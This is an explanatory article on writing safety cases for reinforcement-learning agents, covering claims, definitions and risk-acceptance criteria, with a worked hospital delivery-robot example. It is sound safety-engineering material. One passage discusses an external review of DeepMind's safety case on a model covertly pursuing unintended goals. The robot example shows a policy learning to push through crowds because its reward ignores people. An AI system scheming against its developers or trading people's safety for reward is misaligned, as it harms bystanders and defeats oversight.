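# Defining "acceptably safe" and the environment in safety cases for reinforcement-learning agents

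## Basic ideas of safety cases and reinforcement learning

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railway signals and medical pumps, and operators in some of these industries must have one before they start up. Reinforcement learning produces software by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. The method suits robots and control systems, where nobody can specify the right action for every situation in advance.

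Before collecting evidence, anyone who writes a safety case for a program trained by reinforcement learning has to define how much risk is acceptable, what counts as the system, and what environment the system works in. The environment matters because harm happens there and because the rewards that train the program come from it.

### Harm, hazard, risk and accident

Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or surroundings. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, use a canister of high-pressure gas to explain the terms "hazard" and "accident". A hazard is a potential source of harm. Here it is the pressurised gas, which is present even when nothing goes wrong. The accident is the violent rupture that occurs if the pressure exceeds what the canister wall can hold.

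Risk combines how likely an accident is with how bad it would be. The manufacturer can lower the risk by using stronger metal and adding a valve that releases gas before the wall gives way. Neither measure removes the hazard, because the stove needs the gas to stay under pressure. Risk also depends on where the canister is. It is higher in the boot of a hot car than in a cool cellar, even for the same canister.

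The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a British professional network that publishes guidance on safety cases. Its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) defines safety as freedom from risk of harm "which is not tolerable". A safe system can therefore still carry some risk, and somebody has to decide what risk is tolerable and defend that decision.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this canister is acceptably safe for use on a camping stove". Evidence is the objective material that supports the claim, such as test records, inspections and calculations. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, burst-test results don't show that the canister is acceptably safe until someone explains which claim the tests bear on and why they are enough.

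An argument can be logically valid but unsound because one of its premises is false. SCSC uses the old example in which all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and so Socrates is mortal. If Socrates is actually a cat named after the philosopher, the logic is still valid but the second premise is false. A safety argument can fail in the same way if its premises describe a canister slightly different from the one on sale. Safety arguments are also rarely deductive. For example, successful burst tests, however many, can make it probable but not certain that the next canister will hold.

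Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so many engineers draw them. Goal Structuring Notation, which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, is a widely used way of doing so. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) fixes its symbols:

| Element | Shape | What it might hold for the canister |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The canister is acceptably safe for use on a camping stove |
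| Strategy (how a goal breaks down into smaller ones) | Parallelogram | Argue over each identified hazard in turn |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Burst-test report |
| Context node (the meaning or scope of a claim) | Rounded rectangle | "Use" means outdoors, at temperatures below 50 °C |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The hazard list is complete |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The industry standard permits this test method |

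The reader starts at the top with the top-level claim, the single goal that the whole case supports. Arrows with solid heads run down from it through a strategy to smaller goals, such as "the wall withstands the highest expected pressure" and "the valve opens in time", and then to the evidence. Arrows with hollow heads point sideways to context nodes, assumptions and justifications. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that nobody has yet worked out.

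A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. SCSC states that the notation only records what the author asserts, and that readers must judge for themselves whether the support is adequate. Context nodes deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. If someone changes 50 °C to 80 °C in the table above, a burst test at 50 °C no longer supports the top claim, even though the wording of every goal can stay the same.

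### Where safety cases came from

Much of the history of safety cases follows accidents. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a 1957 fire at Windscale, where Britain produced plutonium, led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. Accounts differ slightly on when safety cases began. *Safety Cases* traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction in British nuclear regulation to 1965. Both can be right if the industry used safety cases before regulation formally introduced them.

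The chemical and oil industries came next. Barrell (1992), then head of offshore safety at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant profoundly influenced the rules for major hazards on land. On 6 July 1988 a disaster on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reports that the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations followed in 1992. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes them as implementing some of Cullen's principal recommendations.

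Standards and regulations now require safety cases for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Engineers in rail, defence and the car industry write them too. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have used safety cases since 2024, but Feakins and colleagues argue that these developers have adopted only part of the practice. Much of the AI work, they say, justifies the release of a finished model, whereas the older industries build the case from the first design decisions through to decommissioning. This criticism applies especially to reinforcement learning, because decisions made during training shape everything the finished system does.

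### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses actions, and the environment is everything outside the agent. Safety engineers use "environment" to mean everything outside the engineered system, which doesn't always cover the same things. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes the interaction between agent and environment as a loop of discrete steps. The agent receives a state, which is a description of the situation, and chooses an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number.

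A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of this loop. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, and the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a cleaner mopped the floor ten minutes ago and it is still slippery, the state must include that slipperiness, or the probabilities will be wrong.

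The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses. Formally it is π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s; in practice it is usually a trained neural network. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 a step after that. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the agent is trained to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

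### A delivery robot

An invented example, modelled on the can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates these quantities. A robot carries parcels down a hospital corridor, which is crowded at the start of one trip in five and otherwise clear. If the corridor is clear, the robot drives. If it is crowded, the robot can drive anyway, with a 2% chance of bumping into someone, or wait a step, after which the corridor has cleared with probability one half. The reward is 10 for a delivery and −1 for each step of waiting, and γ is 0.9.

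| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward | Expected contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Drive | Delivered | 1 | +10 | 0 |
| Crowded | Drive | Delivered | 1 | +10 | 0.02 |
| Crowded | Wait | Clear | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Crowded | Wait | Crowded | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Driving through the crowd has a return of 10. For a policy that always waits until the corridor clears, call the expected return v. The robot loses 1 at once, and then stands either in a clear corridor, worth 10, or in a crowded one, worth v again:

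v = −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × v), which gives v ≈ 6.36.

An agent that trains successfully on this reward will drive through the crowd, because 10 is more than 6.36 and the reward doesn't account for people. Over 1,000 trips, it meets about 200 crowded corridors and bumps into someone about four times. In safety engineering terms, the robot moving among pedestrians is the hazard, and a collision that hurts someone is the accident. The risk depends on how often the robot bumps into people and how badly each collision is likely to hurt them.

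### Cost as a second signal

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each contact. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, did this with a simulated goods vehicle, penalising it by 0.1 for each step inside an unsafe zone and by 10 for hitting an obstacle. The trained vehicle still hit the obstacle in 7.56% of 1,000 test runs, within the 10% its safety requirements allowed.

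An agent weighs penalties against rewards, so a penalty deters unsafe behaviour only if it is large enough. For the hospital robot, with a penalty of 100 per contact, driving through the crowd is worth 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8, more than the 6.36 for waiting, so the agent still drives. With a penalty of 200, driving is worth 6, and the agent waits. The switch comes at a penalty of about 182, which would be hard to guess from looking at the corridor, and this figure changes with the reward. If a manager doubles the reward for a delivery to 20, waiting is worth about 14.5 and driving is worth 16 even with the penalty of 200, so the agent drives through the crowd again.

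The alternative is to count unwanted events separately from the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) sets out the standard formulation, called a constrained Markov decision process. The environment returns a reward and a cost at each step, and training seeks the highest expected reward among policies whose expected accumulated cost stays below a set limit. If each contact has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.001 per trip allows an average of one contact in a thousand trips. Always driving has an expected cost of 0.004 per trip, so it is ruled out however large the reward for a delivery. The limit still permits some contacts, though, and someone has to justify the number chosen.

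### Why a learned policy is harder to argue for

With conventional software, designers specify what the program should do, programmers implement it, and testers compare the result with the specification. A safety case can rely on this process. Machine learning disrupts the first step because, according to Paterson and colleagues, developers typically replace detailed specifications with representative data, from which the system learns its behaviour. Reinforcement learning may not even have a fixed data set to inspect, because the simulator or the real setting generates the data while the agent acts.

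Bragg and Habli attribute the problem to a lack of predictability. Traditional safety methods rely on software that gives the same output for the same input and starting conditions, but a system that keeps learning may later respond differently. This is a difficulty for systems that learn in service. However, many developers freeze the policy once training ends, and a frozen policy always gives the same action probabilities for the same state. Even then, engineers still lack a specification. Imrie and colleagues add that "safe" is hard to define even for a single action in a single state, so engineers have to examine whole sequences of behaviour.

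The hospital robot learned whether to drive through crowds or wait; nobody programmed either behaviour. With the same learning algorithm and corridor, raising the penalty from 100 to 200 changed its behaviour from driving to waiting. Changing the training environment can also change what it learns. If the penalty stays at 200 but the robot trains in a simulator where a crowded corridor clears one step in ten instead of one in two, waiting is worth about −0.5 and driving is still worth 6, so the robot will drive through crowds in the hospital.

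## What the top-level safety claim says and what it leaves to be defined

### Bragg and Habli's argument

Bragg and Habli present their safety argument for reinforcement learning as one diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The top-level claim, G1, is that the reinforcement-learning system is "acceptably safe". Other engineers have to define "acceptably safe", the system and the environment in context nodes beside G1.

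| Node | Content | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The system is acceptably safe | How long the claim lasts |
| Context: "acceptably safe" | The risk that stakeholders accept | Any criterion or number |
| Context: system | What the claim covers | Whether this is the policy, the learning software or the whole machine |
| Context: environment | The surroundings, including users and their values | Any description of them |
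| S1 (strategy) | Argue over the system's possible configurations | Whether the list of configurations is complete |
| G2 | The system is in a safe configuration | Evidence |
| G3 | The system can reconfigure itself safely | Evidence |
| G4 | The system can move safely into a fail-safe state | Evidence |
| G5 | The system is in a fail-safe state | Evidence |

Bragg and Habli single out the environment because it is the system's main point of interaction and determines the reward or cost that the system receives. An error in the environment node can therefore affect both training and testing. If the delivery robot's designers have an inaccurate description of the corridor, the robot may learn the wrong behaviour, and the tests may then measure that behaviour under the wrong conditions. The node also covers who the users and other stakeholders are and what they value, which affects what counts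 as acceptable. For example, patients on crutches may reasonably tolerate fewer bumps than hospital porters would.

Strategy S1 is based on reconfiguration, a change in how the system behaves. G2 covers the system as it currently behaves. G3 covers learning. When a reward or punishment leads the system to change its behaviour, the change must not introduce a new hazard. If no safe change is possible, the system must move safely (G4) into a fail-safe state (G5), where it does less but causes no harm. For the delivery robot, that state might be standing still with the motors off. Whether standing still is safe depends on the environment, because the robot could be blocking a fire exit.

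This strategy suits a system that keeps learning in service. If the developer freezes the policy after training, G3 matters only when the developer updates it, and the argument depends mostly on G2. Yet Bragg and Habli leave G2 undeveloped, noting only that verification and validation, including checks while the system runs, would probably support it. They treat the evidence for G3, G4 and G5 as outside the scope of their paper.

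Splitting G1 into smaller goals does not define its terms either, because the word "safe" reappears in those goals. The system also needs a definition during operation. Bragg and Habli point out that a system can fail safe only if it detects that it can no longer operate safely, which requires both a definition of "safe" and feedback from the environment. Without that definition, testers have no criterion to test against and the robot has no rule for when to stop.

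### A claim about the whole operational life

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) begins with a claim that covers a longer period. Its top-level goal, G0, is that an autonomous system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". The context nodes beside G0 describe the system and define "sufficiently safe".

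The environment appears one level below the top claim, where the strategy divides that claim into two goals. The first is that the system is sufficiently safe inside a defined operating context, which engineers describe in terms of surroundings, capabilities and scenarios. To support this goal, they identify hazardous scenarios, write a specification of safe operation that addresses them, and show that the design meets it. The second goal is that the system remains sufficiently safe outside the context, whether a human has taken over or the machine has strayed. The SACE structure therefore requires the developer to support safety claims both inside and outside the context, whereas under Bragg and Habli's G1 a developer could describe a narrow environment and claim nothing about the rest.

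SACE offers less help with the word "sufficiently". Hawkins and colleagues explain that it is difficult to define because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous machine than from a conventional one, new risks have to be weighed against benefits, and ethical questions arise. They then assume that an acceptable definition exists. Their diagram includes a place for an argument that the definition is acceptable, but they supply no pattern for it, as they do for the parts most affected by autonomy.

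G0 covers the system's whole life, but the activities in SACE all take place before deployment. A developer could complete all of them and still need evidence from maintenance, monitoring and later updates to support G0.

### Absolute and comparative claims

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim absolute if it states that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, such as summarising documents within approved business environments. Bragg and Habli's G1 and SACE's G0 are both absolute claims in this sense. Lee, Zhu and colleagues treat such a claim as a placeholder that more specific claims must fill in.

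A comparative claim, which Lee and colleagues call "marginal", is that a system is at least as safe as another, such as its previous version, on named measures. They recommend this form where nobody can quantify absolute safety. A practical advantage is that testers can run both systems through the same trials, and some of the trials' faults will affect both results alike.

However, one system can be safer than another when both are dangerous. Suppose the hospital's existing robot bumps into someone on 4 trips in 1,000. A new robot that does so on 3 trips in 1,000 is safer, but perhaps nobody ever showed that 4 was acceptable. Risk can also grow over a series of comparisons. If the hospital accepts any update that raises the collision rate by at most 10% over the previous version, ten updates can raise it to about 2.6 times the original, even though each one met the limit.

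Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often relied on being "no worse than" a baseline, without stating whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe or how many failures were allowed. A claim can also combine types. For example, an absolute claim with a well-described environment is in effect what Lee and colleagues call a constrained claim, which holds only within stated limits.

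### A claim with a number and a time limit

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a much more exact claim. A fictional robotics company wants to use an AI agent to write code for its products. The claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 probability of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The safety case is unfinished and the evidence for its new controls doesn't exist yet, so the example shows how to word a claim but is not evidence that any coding agent meets it.

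Most of the claim's precision comes from its definitions. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. A single non-fatal injury therefore does not count, which is not clear from the claim alone. The agent means a particular combination of AI model version, surrounding software and permissions. The claim covers updates made during the three months, but if the company changes any part of the combination, the agent may only propose code until the company has tested it again. Barrett and colleagues describe the company as keeping the claim current throughout the three months, rather than assuming that nothing will change.

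The company in the example uses the agent for three months but counts harm over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. A fault the agent introduces in the third month could injure a factory worker years later. Someone who read only the claim might reasonably think such an injury didn't count.

The weakest part of the claim is the figure of 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues list among the open problems of their case that nobody has derived this figure or assessed how confident anyone should be in it. Whether it is low enough also depends on how many companies run such agents. If a thousand companies each ran one exactly at this limit, they could together expect one case of unacceptable harm about every two and a half years.

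### A checklist for a testable claim

Barrett had earlier led an outside review of a real safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the published case did not define "severe harm". The reviewers also could not tell whether "AI model" included added tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They recommend that reviewers ask for these definitions, and ask how long the case remains valid and how confident the developer is in it.

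Some of this checking can be automated. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes software that checks whether the parts of a safety case fit together. One of its rules requires the property, object and environment to be consistent across claims, arguments and evidence. Evidence from testing last year's robot in an empty warehouse would break such a rule if the claim were about this year's robot in a hospital.

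Adding the number and the time limit from the coding-agent example gives seven items:

| Item | What the author has to state | Entry in the coding-agent example |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | What the claim covers, and which changes end it | Model version, surrounding software and permissions |
| Harm | Which outcomes count | Loss above $10 million, any death, more than one casualty |
| Measure | What testers count or estimate | Probability of causing such harm |
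| Threshold | The highest acceptable value | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exposure or period | How much use, and how long harm counts | Three months of use; harm over the products' lifetime |
| Environment | Where and under what conditions the claim holds | In a separate description |
| Confidence | How sure the evidence must make the reader | Missing |

The system entry can be hard to write because, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), engineers have little guidance on where to draw the boundary around a system that combines parts from several suppliers. The harm entry matters more than it once did because the word "safety" no longer makes clear which harms are meant. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word has spread in AI to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. Two people can therefore agree that a robot is safe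 even though one is thinking of broken bones and the other of patients' privacy.

The simulated goods vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained illustrates three of the other items. Besides limiting collisions, they required it to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions before its energy ran out and to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

As worded, the requirement about unsafe zones limits every mission, but Imrie and colleagues tested it against an average, which was 15.94 steps in the developers' trials. Many missions could exceed 20 steps even if the average is below 20.

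The vehicle reached its goal in 60.2% of 1,000 trials, just above the required 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%, so the true success rate could easily be below the requirement.

The results also depended on the environment. In 250 trials, a separate verification team started the vehicle close to the obstacle instead of at random. The average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps and the success rate was 57.6%, so the vehicle missed two requirements that it had met with random starts. There were too few trials to tell whether the success rate had really fallen. Still, a claim that the vehicle meets its requirements is incomplete unless it states where the vehicle starts.

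### Rewriting a claim about the delivery robot

A hospital manager might begin with this claim: "The delivery robot is acceptably safe for use in the hospital." It is hard to think of a test result that would prove it false. With invented values for the seven items, it could become:

"The delivery robot, running policy version 3 without further learning and with its speed limiter on, will bump into a person on at most 1 trip in 1,000 on average. This applies to its first twelve weeks in the ground-floor corridor, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., provided at most 1 trip in 5 starts in a crowd. The evidence must support this rate with 95% confidence."

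If the claim is false, a tester can now show it. At 4 bumps per 1,000 trips, a robot that always drives through crowds fails, while one that always waits passes.

Writing the claim out also reveals hidden choices. At 50 trips a day, the robot makes 4,200 trips in twelve weeks, so a robot that exactly meets the limit will bump into about four people. Someone has to justify that number with a risk criterion. The claim also counts bumps, which are easy to record, but the harm that matters is injury, so the safety case needs another argument about how often a bump injures someone, and how badly. Other hazards, such as fingers caught in the parcel hatch, need claims of their own.

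### Choosing definitions to make the claim true

Whoever writes the definitions can choose ones that the system already meets. The version of the delivery robot that always drives through crowds fails the claim above, but the hospital could make it pass by changing only the claim. If the claim is restricted to night-time, when perhaps one trip in 25 starts in a crowd, the rate falls to 0.8 bumps per 1,000 trips. If the claim still covers daytime but counts only injuries that need treatment, and one bump in ten causes such an injury, the rate is 0.4 per 1,000 trips.

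Real safety cases also leave terms to be defined. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. The outside reviewers answered that, until society agrees, DeepMind has to state the scale of harm that its safety case covers. To continue their review, they chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. Barrett and colleagues later noted that many of DeepMind's customers would find such a threshold far too high.

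Feakins and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about catastrophic harm. They ask whether giving an AI system a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. The pressurised gas in the canister example was a hazard before anything went wrong. A high threshold for harm can lead a developer to overlook hazards that have so far caused only small accidents.

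Changing a definition can be legitimate, though. In the coding-agent example, Barrett and colleagues could not support the claim they first wanted to make. They widened the system to include the company's software development process and the wider environment of its robots, and added controls there. They also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with one about whether to pay for more safety work. These changes made the case easier to argue because they added safeguards and lowered the standard of evidence required.

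A useful test is whether anything changes in practice when the wording does. The night-time claim is honest if the hospital locks the robot away at 7 a.m. If the robot keeps working all day, the new wording only excludes most of the bumps from the claim without preventing them. Those bumps would still fall under SACE's second goal, which covers operation outside the defined context.

Involving independent people makes it harder for a developer to choose definitions that the robot will pass. Imrie and colleagues kept the verification plan from the developers, and the trials close to the obstacle came from that plan. DeepMind's outside reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for evidence that it was safe. Fixing the definitions before testing also helps, because nobody yet knows which wording the robot will pass. These measures don't settle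 whether 1 bump in 1,000 trips is acceptable, but they stop the developer from choosing the number to fit the results.

### Claims limited to the moment of deployment

Feakins and colleagues object to AI safety cases that only justify the release of a finished model, because final tests that find nothing wrong are not enough. They compare AI models with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines before release, for instance by studying the effects of bird strikes, but the case for an engine's safety also rests on decisions made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues single out a framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, which ties each safety case to a "deployment window" and concentrates on the decision to deploy.

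This criticism applies more to the evidence than to the length of the claim, since a three-month claim can rest on years of design records. Short claims also have an advantage for software that changes often, because the developer has to renew them. A ten-year claim made on the first day depends on updates that nobody has written yet.

Renewal works only if someone collects evidence after deployment, which seems to be rare. Of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring during operation and to action by the people responsible.

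A safety case for the delivery robot that covered only deployment could report that the robot waited for every crowd in its final tests. The kind of case Feakins and colleagues want would also record why the engineers set the penalty for a bump at 200 rather than 100, and how they checked that simulated crowds clear as quickly as real ones. It would name the person who counts the crowds after deployment and specify what happens if more than one trip in five starts in a crowd.

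## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The claim about the delivery robot allows one bump in 1,000 trips, but the hospital still needs a reason for that number. Engineers and regulators use several criteria to set such limits. Some cap the risk to any one person, others compare the new system with an older one or with a human, and one relies largely on judgement. A robot can pass under one criterion and fail under another, so the safety case has to state the criterion as well as the number.

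### Fixed limits and reasonable effort

British safety regulation divides risk into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, requires an operator whose risk is intolerable to reduce it "almost irrespective of cost". In the middle region, the risk is tolerable only if the operator shows that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the higher the risk, the fuller the demonstration must be. In the lowest region, the risk is broadly acceptable. The operator can then rely on up-to-date, relevant codes, standards and good practice, although a developer of a learned policy may find few of these.

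The boundaries come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* and refer to one person's risk of death in a year. The intolerable region begins at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both.

In the middle region, the operator has to weigh cost against safety, and British law gives safety more weight by requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The hospital would have to fit a £400 soft bumper that prevents one injury a year, but it wouldn't have to spend £2 million on a second corridor for the same benefit. A robot that met the test last year may fail it once a better sensor becomes cheap.

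The upper limit is needed because reasonable effort can still leave too much risk. For example, a program that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build at a sensible price, but a car that relied on it would still be far too dangerous.

### From a yearly limit to a limit per encounter

An engineer who tests a robot trip by trip can't directly use a yearly risk of death. The engineer first has to divide it by the number of times a year that a person meets the robot. Suppose a porter passes the robot 20 times a day on 250 working days, which makes 5,000 encounters a year. The hospital decides to apply the public's limit of 1 in 10,000 instead of the workers' limit, because the porters never agreed to work beside a robot. The limit per encounter is then:

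(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 5,000 = 0.00000002, or 2 in 100 million.

No hospital could check such a figure by counting deaths, so it also needs to know what fraction of bumps are fatal. If the robot bumps into the porter once in every 1,000 encounters, which works out to five times a year, it stays within the limit only if at most one bump in 50,000 is fatal.

This calculation assigns the porter's whole allowance of risk to the robot. If the hospital wants that allowance to cover lifts, gas cylinders and everything else that could kill a porter at work, the robot can have only a share of it. A tenth would lower the robot's limit to 2 in a billion per encounter.

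The choice of whose risk to calculate matters even more. A visitor who meets the robot 50 times a year could face a 2 in a million risk of death at each encounter and still be within the yearly limit. But the same risk per encounter would give the porter a 1 in 100 risk of death every year. The hospital therefore has to base the per-encounter limit on the person who meets the robot most often.

Limiting the risk to each person doesn't limit the number of deaths. If 500 people in one hospital each faced the maximum yearly risk, the hospital could expect one death every 20 years. HSE's guidance has separate criteria for societal risk, the risk to people as a group.

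### Comparing a new system with existing risks

French railway engineers require a new system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or overall at least as good as the comparable system already in use. Under this rule, the hospital's robot could injure no more people each year than its porters do with trolleys. The word "overall" lets designers make one hazard worse if they reduce another by at least as much. Matching the old system can also be too easy. If the £400 bumper would halve the injuries the robot causes, the hospital could leave it off under the French rule but not under ALARP. The rule is also hard to apply to many AI systems because they do jobs no earlier machine could.

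Minimum endogenous mortality bases its limit on the yearly death rate of the safest age group, so it needs no earlier machine for comparison. That group is children between about 5 and 15, and engineers conventionally put their rate at 2 in 10,000. A new technical system may add only a small fraction of that rate, usually a twentieth, which gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. For the porter, the limit is 2 in a billion per encounter, ten times stricter than the public's limit. Developers of learned policies may find such a low rate very hard to achieve and even harder to demonstrate.

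Developers of self-driving cars often aim instead for a positive risk balance, meaning that automated vehicles cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. This can be an easier target, but it becomes harder to meet as roads get safer. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation by Britain's Department for Transport, the government wants 65% fewer deaths and serious injuries on the roads by 2035. If it succeeds, a vehicle slightly safer than today's average driver could be more dangerous than the average driver of 2035. Hawkins and colleagues also doubt that direct comparison is always an effective test, since people may judge autonomous and conventional systems differently.

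Absence of unreasonable risk is the loosest criterion. Car-industry standards define an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts, which is nearly circular. In practice, the manufacturer presents its hazards, safeguards and evidence, and an assessor decides whether the remaining risk is reasonable. The assessor can reject a robot that repeatedly fails to notice wheelchairs, even if its average record is excellent. However, two competent assessors can disagree about the same evidence.

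### When total harm falls but one group suffers more

Suppose that porters with trolleys injure eight people a year in the hospital, and the robot would injure six:

| People injured per year | Trolleys | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 2 |
| Patients | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

The robot meets both the positive risk balance criterion and the French rule. But it doubles injuries among patients, perhaps because it has learned to rely on people stepping aside, which patients on crutches can't do. A limit on individual risk would rule out the robot only if the robot raised some patient's risk above that limit.

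Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, argues that a favourable total is not enough. He would also require, among other things, that the vehicle not shift risk onto vulnerable people and not drive negligently. Human drivers are already held to the second requirement. Someone who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian can't escape blame by pointing to twenty years without a crash, and Koopman thinks a company shouldn't be able to excuse reckless driving by pointing to its fleet's average. British regulators have long recognised the concern about fairness. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* notes that society may want to control risks it considers unfair.

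Defenders of the human comparison reply that it is the only practical baseline. The Department for Transport asked whether self-driving vehicles should be safer than careful and competent drivers. It found no definition of that higher standard, and industry respondents said nobody could measure it. The Department also expects that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could save lives.

This is a good reason to keep the comparison, but not to reject Koopman's constraints, because a regulator can use both. The hospital could require the robot to injure fewer people overall than the trolleys do, and no more patients than they do. There is some evidence that self-driving cars can meet both kinds of requirement. Research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. *Automated vehicles* reports that Waymo's fleet had 85% fewer serious-injury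 crashes than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. These figures come from one company, and the comparison is with average drivers, a lower standard than careful and competent ones.

### How regulators word the test for automated driving

The United Nations' new rules for self-driving vehicles require the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already include the first requirement. Manufacturers must document that the driving system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users.

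A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the new rules in June 2026 with support from China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, a UN Regulation, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, can use the other, a Global Technical Regulation, as a basis for national rules.

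A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's parties six months to object to the UN Regulation. The Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

The rules contain no single pass mark. They rely instead on a safety case, as the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Whoever writes a safety case therefore has to work out what "competent and careful" means for that vehicle.

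The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), American car makers' trade association, supports the Global Technical Regulation overall but objects that its human-driver test has no defined baseline and no method for showing that a vehicle matches it. US law requires vehicle standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can tell whether they comply. The Alliance also opposes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors can be blocked and no vehicle can stop instantly. It would rather base the rules on unreasonable risk, which would allow for unavoidable crashes, but "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "careful". Its other proposal, to set measurable criteria for specific driving scenarios, better addresses its objection to the human-driver test.

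Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, takes the opposite view of the human comparison. It argues that the automated system has the driver's role once it is on, so regulators should evaluate it as a driver, against standards they can enforce. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the UN rules, under which manufacturers should explain how they apply the human-driver concept and may compare the vehicle with data on real drivers, a set of expected behaviours, or both.

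Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, almost the same phrase that a typical safety case uses. The transport secretary must explain how to judge this in a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer.

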